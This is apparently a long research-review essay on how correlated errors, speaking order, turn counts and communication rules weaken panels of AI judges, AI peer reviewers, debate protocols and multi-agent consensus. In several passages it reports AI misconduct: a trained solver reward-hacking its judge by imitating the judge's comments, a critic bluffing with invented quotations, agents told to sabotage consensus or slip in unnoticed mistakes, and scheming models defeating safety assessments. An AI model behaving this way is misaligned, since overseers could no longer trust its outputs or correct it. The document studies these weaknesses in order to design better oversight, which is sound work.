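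Buying judges from different companies did not help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of counting votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges. The methods that consistently helped closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

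More judges and newer models have not solved the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three collections of sentences and found that together they were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Other measures, which compare the panel's labels with the whole spread of human opinion, gave 2.3 to 6.5. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes.

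Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the verdicts from three recent language models matched its answer. If their errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated those errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect a difference in scoring convention, since Jev and the language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters on most tasks with graded scales. Still, a developer who sends a doubtful verdict from one of these judges to another shouldn't expect the second to be much of an independent check.

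### Whether hard questions explain the shared errors

Judges can make the same mistakes because they share a defect or because some questions are hard. Most of a class can miss a difficult exam question even if the students didn't all learn from the same bad textbook.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, concluded that question difficulty accounts for most joint failure. Across 27,842 test questions, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means they failed together no more often than chance. After Zinner used a statistical model to account for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. A separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small remaining dependence between models from different families. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*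 (2026) reports a similar drop when the analysis allows questions to differ in difficulty.

Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. The studies probably disagree mainly because they measure difficulty differently. Kohli counted an item as hard if people disagreed about it. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' successes and failures, so a question that every model gets wrong counts as hard, even if people find it easy.

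In the blind spot example, an analyst who sorted the items by how often the judges fail would label the blind spot "very hard" and the rest "fairly easy". Within each group the judges' errors are independent, so the leftover correlation would be zero, but the panel would still be wrong at least 10% of the time.

Kohli's measure has a weakness, because people can agree on an item that is hard for other reasons. Still, on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred collected for each item. These panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Because the draws for each item were independent, the panels' losses came entirely from some items being more contentious than others. This kind of difficulty therefore substantially reduces how many votes a panel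 is worth, but the AI judges lost more.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. The models erred on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was reduced. Shared training text, the way the questions were written, and mistakes in the answer key could all produce this, although an audit suggested that the answer key was not the main source. When most of the guesses are too high, the median guess is too high as well.

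The reason judges share a mistake matters a great deal for what to do next, though not for how often the panel's verdict is wrong. If people also find an item hard, replacing the judges with different models or with people may change little, and the sensible response is to collect more evidence or admit uncertainty. If only the models find it hard, a person may catch the mistake at once, but somebody has to know which items to send. Items that are easy for people but hard for every AI judge are also ideal for an adversary trying to get bad work past a panel that no person checks.

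### Giving the judges something to check against

Many protocols ask a person to step in when the judges disagree. This can't catch a shared mistake, because the judges agree. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often three small language models make the same mistake when checking facts. They took true claims and changed a number or a name in each. All three judges accepted the claims with altered numbers about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the claims with altered names about 18 times as often.

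The average correlations behind those two figures were nearly the same, at 0.40 and 0.37. At a given correlation, the multiple grows as errors become rarer, because multiplying three small probabilities gives a very small prediction. By this measure, a panel of accurate judges can be further from independence than a panel of poor ones.

Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, and the number of false claims that all three accepted fell to zero. This was a best case, since the references were known to be reliable and relevant. When a simple search engine chose the references, the judges still accepted fewer false claims than before, but they rejected more true ones.

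An adversary needs no skill to exploit a blind spot that all the judges share. Changing how the votes are counted does not remove the failure, as Kohli's attempts show, and in that respect the panel resembles the five software reviewers who approve everything. But a protocol's rules also determine what the judges see. With the same three judges and the same majority vote, a rule that supplied reliable references removed the unanimous errors. A shared blind spot is therefore a structural failure where such a rule exists. Where nobody has a reliable reference, which is often why people wanted a panel, changing the rules may not fix it.

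### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Reviewing a paper is more open-ended than choosing a label, and closer to the work people want AI overseers to do. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The eight reviews combined still omitted between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

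Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together, but no closer to the human ones. In another experiment, nine models acted as the conference's decision-makers. All nine disagreed with the actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. So mistakes can spread through what the judges read as well as through how developers trained them. Requiring judges to write their verdicts before seeing anyone else's would at least stop mistakes from spreading through what they read.

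The human reviews are not a perfect standard. The study measured agreement with what people wrote and decided at the time, and its main count of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only the models had noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. That is compatible with Wei's results, because eight reviewers can all be excellent and still overlook the same flaw. A journal that has read one of their reviews then learns less than it might expect from the other seven.

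In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, so AI reviewers could be scored against known errors instead of human judgement. The best single system, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. This is the best evidence that a mixed group of AI reviewers can be much better than any one of its members.

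However, Litvak counted an error as found if any one system mentioned it, whereas a majority vote would have required more than half of them to do so. Pooling comments this way suits a search for flaws better than a vote does, because different reviewers notice different things. Its drawback is false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, so a reviewer that objected to everything would score 100 out of 100. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and somebody would have to sort through them. CMU Paper Reviewer, a project that compared human reviewers with three AI ones, found that between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' points were factually wrong, against 8% for the highest-rated human reviewer. If Litvak's systems were wrong at a similar rate, more than 500 of their comments would be mistaken.

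All eleven systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates measured for each system, the chance of all of them missing even one error would have been under 2%. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. In one, the deleted text included the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion. An author needs no particular skill to leave out an awkward fact, and may not even be trying to deceive anyone.

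Authors can also exploit biases that AI reviewers share. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers, without any new scientific results. This is a scripted attack that takes very little effort. If the reviewers all score the same style highly, adding more of them would not offer much protection.

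### Safety assessments built from many studies

The same arithmetic applies to combining studies as to combining votes. Several AI developers hope to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. The plan would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no model involved is scheming and every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

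Their example has ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose the researchers initially put the chance that the model is scheming at 20%. Each paper is twice as likely to report a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and all ten results are reassuring. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance falls from 20% to about 0.02%.

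Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would look as reassuring as a safe one. A scheming model then has at least a tenth of a safe model's chance of producing these ten results, so the results can lower the odds of scheming by at most a factor of ten. The chance of scheming is now about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the first estimate, and no number of further studies based on the same theory can bring it below 2.4%. A blind spot shared by a panel of judges limits what their agreement can show in the same way.

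Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such connections. AI agents may share training data, weights or a reward model, and so inherit the same errors. The people who review their work share biases. Studies often share methods and assumptions, whoever carries them out. Human research has the second and third problems too, but automation adds the first and can produce far more studies than anyone could check for hidden connections. Some connections may appear only among three or more studies, as with the three judges whose errors were uncorrelated in pairs. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once.

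Measuring the correlation is much harder here than for a panel of judges. Kohli could compare the judges' verdicts with a hundred human labels for each item. There is no comparable collection of advanced models known to be scheming or not, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that deploying a model to find out whether it is scheming could itself be catastrophic. Anyone combining the studies therefore has to estimate how much they depend on each other, without a reliable way to check that estimate.

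Having AI agents debate the assessment would not obviously solve this. Debate breaks a claim into smaller steps that a person can judge, and it works most simply when the claim follows logically from those steps. But in a safety assessment, each step gives a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine these probabilities. A later version, prover-estimator debate, relies on an independence assumption of its own.

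To reduce the problem, they suggest that researchers could map the assumptions that studies share, using diagrams that show how each uncertain claim depends on others. Researchers could also base the assessment on a few especially informative studies, which leaves fewer connections to model. But if an AI agent chooses those studies, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement about which evidence matters, and the agent may have the same blind spots as the agents that did the research.

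## Speaking order and number of turns in debates

When people or models speak in turn, one speaker's mistake can spread to those who follow. The first speaker answers without seeing any other answer, but each later speaker has read all the earlier ones, so the first answer may influence all the rest.

A simpler effect, easily confused with this one, is that a judge who reads two finished answers may prefer whichever comes first, or last, on the page. Swapping the answers reveals this preference because only their positions change. A debate where the sides take turns doesn't allow such a swap. The second side's opening may already reply to the first side's, so letting the second side go first means holding a new debate with different words.

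Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which side had won written debates from a public website. Both models tended to favour the side listed second in the question and the side that had spoken last. In a set of debates where the last speaker had won exactly half the time, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 63% to 67% of cases, depending on how the question labelled the two sides. The website's human voters may have had a similar bias. Across about 6,000 debates, they chose the last speaker 67.5% of the time, although some of those speakers may have deserved to win because they had the chance to answer everything.

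### Two weak models and one strong one

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026) tested the effect of speaking order in debates between two copies of a weak language model and one copy of a stronger model. The three agents took turns answering a multiple-choice question for four rounds, each reading everything said so far. The majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues put the strong model either first or last and kept the models, questions and instructions the same. They used ten pairings of weak and strong models and 798 questions from four standard tests.

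They also asked each model every question on its own. On about 45% of the questions, the weak and strong models disagreed before the debate and the group settled on one of their two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer in 79.8% of these cases when the strong model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The weak models' share therefore doubled, from 20% to 41%, although their capability was the same in both orders.

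| Test | Strong model prevails, speaking first | Strong model prevails, speaking last | Group accuracy, strong model first | Group accuracy, strong model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

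Overall, the groups answered 68.8% of questions correctly when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. In either order, they did better than the strong models alone, which averaged 62.3%. The weak models alone averaged 41.3%.

Speaking order affected accuracy much less than it affected who won. A change of 21 points across 45% of the questions means that order decided the winner on roughly one question in ten, but accuracy changed by only 2.3 points. The effect on accuracy was smaller because the score is the same whichever model wins when both are wrong, and because the weak models are sometimes right.

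One debate shows how a strong model that speaks after weak ones can abandon a correct answer. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, the two weak models spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. The strong model immediately agreed with them and never mentioned its own answer, so the others had no chance to consider it, and all three kept the wrong answer to the end.

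Xu and colleagues also checked whether the effects depended on the capability gap, the difference between the strong and weak models' scores when each worked alone. At the average gap of 21 percentage points, speaking first raised the strong model's share of disagreements by 21 points. Each extra point of gap reduced this advantage by about 0.39 points, so the estimated advantage is about 25 points at an 11-point gap and about 17 points at a 31-point gap.

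The effect on accuracy did not change measurably with the gap. This may be because a much stronger model loses fewer disagreements by going last, but each loss is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

When the strong model spoke last, it followed two copies of the same weak model, which would usually agree with each other. The disadvantage of speaking last could therefore come partly from hearing two agents agree. The strong model never spoke between the two copies. An experiment that placed it there, or that used only one weak model, would help to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of speaking order. The weak models were also trying to answer correctly. Replacing them with a script that gives random answers would show how much speaking first helps an agent with no skill.

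### From cooperation to debate

These agents were cooperating. They had instructions to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice, and any of them could change its answer. Debaters competing for a judge's verdict each have an answer to defend. An honest debater therefore has good reason to keep a correct answer after hearing its opponent, so what happened in the debate about the key should be less common.

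The order can still influence the judge. A judge who has heard only the first side may form a view early and let it affect how they read the second side's arguments. The first speaker can also choose which facts to raise, and the second may have to use some of its words to answer them. But if each side gets the same number of turns, the second speaker has the last word. Xu and colleagues' experiment had no separate judge, so it can't show which of these advantages is larger.

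Their result applies more directly to protocols in which several reviewers discuss a case before voting. If the first reviewer to speak approves bad work, the others may drop objections they would have raised on their own. A careless reviewer, or one who approves everything, could cause this as easily as a hostile one.

### When later positions have more influence

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Each agent first answered alone, then all the agents read the full list of answers at the same time and updated their own. Putting the correct answers last in the list raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points for one small model and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o mini.

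The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues changed the position of finished answers on a page, while Xu and colleagues changed what each agent had read before it wrote anything. A model could give the most weight to the last answer on a list and also be easily swayed when it speaks third.

Only someone who already knows the correct answer can put it last. Zhang and colleagues instead put the answer with the most agreement last, which raised accuracy by 2.0 points for GPT-4o mini and by up to 9.6 points for smaller models. This rule is sensible when the majority is usually right, but it gives extra weight to mistakes that most agents share.

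The influence of speaking order can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of three agents: a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one. Order significantly affected the agents' stated attitudes to abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, who had spoken first made little difference to their attitudes.

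Extra rounds did not have this effect on Xu and colleagues' agents, whose answers still depended on speaking order after four rounds. In a pilot test, most groups had reached agreement by then, and further rounds changed little. Once every agent has accepted the same wrong answer, no agent is left to argue against it. A debater with an assigned side keeps arguing. The political debates may therefore be a better guide to how extra rounds affect adversarial debates, although they measured attitudes and had no correct answers.

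### Human judges and detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied 369 human judges in October 2026. Each judge read one AI-written debate about a detective story, but not the story itself. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns to describe the case, make their arguments and rebut each other, for six turns in total.

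In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten side used far more words than necessary, added professional-sounding jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or kept returning to the facts in its opening. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit in some debates and the other side in others, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

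The share of judges who sided with the first speaker was 66.9% when that speaker used the manipulative rhetoric and 49.7% when the second speaker used it. The average shift towards the side that used it was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

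The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so a debater who just wrote at length might gain less. In the debates with no manipulation, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used manipulative rhetoric. Only 72 people judged those debates, so this could easily be chance.

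Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulated side. These 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a gap of about 22 points. For rhetoric, the difference between manipulating one side and manipulating the other was 17 points. The 8.6-point effect of rhetoric is half of that difference, so it can't be compared directly with the 22-point gap.

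A more serious problem is that the study used only four stories, and the order never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in the stories about a leprechaun's trophy and a missing briefcase. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was as follows:

| Story | Position of the true side | Judges' accuracy |
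|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 66% |
| Trophy | Second | 51% |
| Briefcase | Second | 29% |

An advantage for the first speaker would produce this pattern, but so would the first two stories being easier. Even if order made no difference and Liu and colleagues had chosen at random which two of the four stories would have the true side first, the two easiest would both have ended up in that group one time in six. They report that the difference is highly significant, but their calculation treats each judge as independent evidence. Everyone who judged a given story saw the same order, so there are only four independent cases for testing the effect of order. The result for rhetoric is much safer because every story had versions with each side manipulated. Running each story in both orders would protect the result for speaking order in the same way.

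Earlier evidence about human judges is more reassuring. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read, though the judge saw quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges were correct 88% of the time and showed little preference for the side shown first or second, while AI judges often changed their verdict when the two sides swapped places. However, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, so the study measured the effect of order on the page, not any advantage from speaking first.

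### One more turn for a weakened judge

The number of turns can matter as much as their order, as in the debate about where to go on vacation. An August 2026 Google DeepMind study suggests that one more turn can sometimes make up for a less capable judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted as both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct, and each role earned more reward the more often the judge sided with it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress.

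Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at about 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With this rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic but no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable than the standard judge's, but they deteriorated at a similar rate.

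Adding the rebuttal therefore offset most of the effect that a less capable judge had on the model it was training. The rebuttal worked partly because it gave the judge more help from the stronger model. It also gave the solver the last word. Under the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the critic spoke last, the solver could not point this out. Testing a version with a fourth turn, in which the critic answers the rebuttal, would show whether the benefit came from the additional turn or from letting the solver speak last.

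Adding turns to a debate does not always help. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had earlier found, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5, became less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate.

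Training may explain some of the disagreement. The 2024 studies used models that had not been trained with rewards for debating, and Kenton and colleagues suggested that trained debaters might make better use of later rounds. An extra turn helps only if the honest side has a useful reply and enough computing power to find it. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater defending the right one had picked poor quotations, sometimes repeating ones it had already used.

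Longer debates also make it easier for a debater to win through length alone. In early training runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but note that such limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

### Swapped orders and simultaneous turns

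The remedy that takes the least work is to decide at random who goes first. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judging each question in both orders doubled the amount of judging without significantly improving average accuracy, and suggested that randomising the positions was enough. This is reasonable for comparing two models over many debates, because neither gets the better position more often. But if the order affects a particular verdict, randomising makes that verdict depend partly on luck.

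The same study compared debates in which the sides took turns with debates in which they wrote simultaneously, and found no significant difference in the judge's average accuracy. This is weaker evidence that order is harmless than it seems, because the true answer was equally likely to be in either position. If speaking second made a debater 10 points more likely to win, accuracy would rise by 10 points when the debater with the true answer spoke second and fall by 10 points when that debater spoke first, so the average would not change. Reporting accuracy separately for each position, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

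Holding every debate in both orders can reveal a verdict that depends on the order, but someone still has to decide how to handle it. Suppose judges are right 63% of the time when the true side speaks first and 41% when it speaks second, in every case. Two judges hear the same case, one in each order, and make independent errors. They agree on the right answer 26% of the time, agree on the wrong one 22% of the time, and disagree 52% of the time. When they agree, they are right only 54% of the time. Swapping the order here is useful mainly for showing how little the judges know, but it doubles the number of debates and leaves most cases undecided.

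If the sides write simultaneously, neither can react to the other within a round. This removes the advantage of speaking first. It also allows a kind of swap that takes less work, because the judge can read the same arguments in either order. Khan and colleagues made this swap in every debate that an AI judge assessed. But neither side can answer what the other says in the final round, so both can make false claims there that nobody has a chance to rebut. When the sides take turns, only the last speaker can do this.

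For cooperating agents, Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the strong model last but telling it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. In the debate about the key, it kept its correct answer, and both weak models adopted it in the second round. Across all the tests, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, recovering most of the 2.3 points lost when the strong model spoke last. Giving the same instruction to the weak models lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Both this remedy and putting the strongest model first require knowing in advance which agent to trust, and people often use an oversight protocol because they don't know that.

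## Quorums, deadlines and lines of communication in groups of agents

Engineers who build a system from many computers rarely know in advance which one will fail, so they look for rules that work whichever one it is. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A member with a crash fault, like the silent fifth member of the committee, follows the rules until it stops for good. A member with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different members. A reviewer who approves everything has this kind of fault.

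A member needs no skill to crash. Byzantine members may be very skilled, but the best-known proof about them only requires the dishonest member to send a false message that a short script could generate.

### Three generals and one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

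With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. If the commander is the traitor and did order Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to obey for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

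Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups by having each of the three generals simulate several others. With unsigned messages, this gives the limit N ≥ 3B + 1, so more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

Random behaviour does a lot of damage in the smallest case, with one commander and two lieutenants. If the lieutenants simply obey, a commander who chooses each order by coin toss will make them act differently half of the time. Under a stricter rule, a lieutenant attacks only if both the commander's order and the other lieutenant's report are "attack". The two lieutenants then act the same way whatever the commander does, but a lieutenant who reports at random will cancel half of a loyal commander's attacks.

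Signatures remove the problem because Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order if nobody can forge the commander's signature, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages allow a solution for any number of traitors. The traitors are as cunning as before, so the failure with three generals comes from the rules about messages.

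However, signatures prove who said something, and an overseer also needs to know whether it is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argue that neither decision is bad in that case. That argument doesn't apply to a safety check, where the work may be dangerous even if the honest reviewers are split.

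### A member who stops at the wrong moment

Lamport and colleagues assumed that a general can tell when a message has failed to arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) dropped this assumption in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. In their model, every message eventually arrives intact but may take any length of time, and the members have no shared clock, so they can't tell a dead member from a slow one. If even one member may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision.

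A group waiting for one member's message may not know whether that member has failed or the message is slow. If the member has failed and the group keeps waiting, it will wait forever. If the message is only slow and the group goes ahead, some members may decide with it and others without it, and they may reach different decisions.

Fischer and colleagues generalize this in a proof about a group choosing between 0 and 1. A situation is open if the group could still reach either decision. They first show that some starting situation is open. If none were, then starting with every member preferring 0 and switching them to 1 one at a time, some single switch would change the group's decision. But the member whose preference switched might stop before sending anything, and the others would then have to decide the same way in both situations, which is a contradiction.

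The next step is to show that the network can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the group's decision open. If it does this forever, every message is delivered but the group never decides.

The group stalls in this endless run even though no agent stops, because its protocol has to allow for one stopping and the delays come at exactly the wrong times. Ordinary congestion is unlikely to keep causing such delays, so the theorem shows that a stall is always possible but doesn't establish how often to expect one. An agent that does stop at a bad time can also stall the group, and the timing needn't be as exact. Every protocol of this kind has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", during which one missing agent can keep all the others waiting.

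Whether the group is guaranteed to reach a decision depends on when the member stops. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if more than half of the members are alive at the start and none of them stops later.

### What coin tosses and time limits recover

Fischer and colleagues suggest two ways around their theorem. One is to require a decision with probability 1 instead of strictly guaranteeing one. In a simplified example, five stuck members each toss a coin every round to choose a side. All five coins match one time in sixteen, so the chance that the group is still stuck after 50 rounds is about 4%. That chance shrinks with more rounds but never reaches zero, so a randomised protocol can't guarantee a decision by any deadline.

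The other option is to assume something about time. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks between fully synchronous and fully asynchronous ones, including one where messages have a maximum delay but nobody knows what it is. The distributed computing conference DISC (2007) summed up the practical lesson in its prize citation for the paper: a protocol may stall while the network is unstable, but it can always avoid contradictory decisions, and it makes progress whenever the network is stable enough.

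A fixed deadline goes further by ending the wait, but it treats slow members as if they had failed, and somebody has to decide what happens when the deadline passes.

### Language models that must agree on a number

The experiment by Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich had none of these timing problems. Every agent heard from every other agent in every round, and each run lasted at most 50 rounds. With no adversary, an ordinary program could finish in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

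The language models did much worse at this. Without an adversary, they succeeded 41.6% of the time, where success meant that all the agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. That rate is an average over two models, Qwen3-14B, which succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-8B, which succeeded 15.8% of the time. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents about possible saboteurs when there were none also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

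Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, using the larger model. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number. With 25 runs per setting, a success rate near one half is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

The stopping rule is an obvious possible cause, because its threshold was two-thirds of all agents, including the hostile ones. The table is based on the assumption that hostile agents never vote to stop.

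| Hostile agents | Total agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 | The group can never stop |

With four hostile agents, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. If each does so 90% of the time once their numbers match, they succeed in 43% of rounds, compared with 96% when six votes are enough. But at 43% per round the average wait is under three rounds, so the vote requirement alone should not use up 50 rounds. It also can't explain why a single hostile agent did so much damage, since the group needs six honest votes with or without that agent.

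The honest agents' instructions may be part of the explanation. According to one line, all agents must propose the same number to win. According to another, hostile agents might never agree, and this was fine. An honest agent that took the first line literally would keep waiting for a single holdout, especially as it couldn't tell which agents were honest.

A script that proposed a random number each round and never voted to stop would give the honest agents the same reason to wait. Berdoz and colleagues tested only language models told to sabotage the group, so it is unknown how much of the damage required a language model.

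Other groups of models also get stuck without an adversary. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) put twelve agents with different characters on a simulated jury, and 17 of 18 trials ended with no verdict. Telling the jurors to keep an open mind raised one model's average from two vote changes per trial to six, but all three of that model's juries given this instruction still failed to agree.

Agreement may be easier when there are fewer options. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that large groups of language models can coordinate on one of two options by following the majority. Approving or rejecting work is also a choice between two options, so it may suit language models better than choosing among 51 numbers. But agents that follow the majority will also follow it when it is wrong, as the strong model did when it spoke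 after two weak ones.

### Who hears whom

A faulty agent can do more damage in some patterns of communication than in others. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems of language-model agents. In the linear systems, each agent hands its work to the next. In the flat ones, agents talk as equals. In the hierarchical ones, an agent above the others compares their answers. With one faulty agent, average scores out of 100 fell as follows:

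| Structure | Average loss | Example of the faulty agent | Agent giving the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5 points | One of two debaters | Judge |
| Flat | 10.5 points | Assistant | User agent |
| Linear | 23.7 points | Programmer | Tester |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same task and can ignore a bad one. That is plausible, but the comparison favours hierarchies in two ways. First, one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were tested only on programming, the task that faulty agents damaged most, whereas both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks. Second, the faulty agent was never the judge, and a careless judge could ruin the result however good the debaters were.

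The same study also separates the effect of the faulty agent's skill from that of the other agents' skill. In some tests, a separate program inserted mistakes into the faulty agent's messages. Upgrading the agents from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o reduced the average loss only from 12.1 to 11.3 points, so making the other agents more capable barely helped. In other tests, the faulty agent had instructions to make mistakes that the others wouldn't notice. The same upgrade raised the loss from 11.4 to 18.2 points, because the faulty agent had also become better at making such mistakes.

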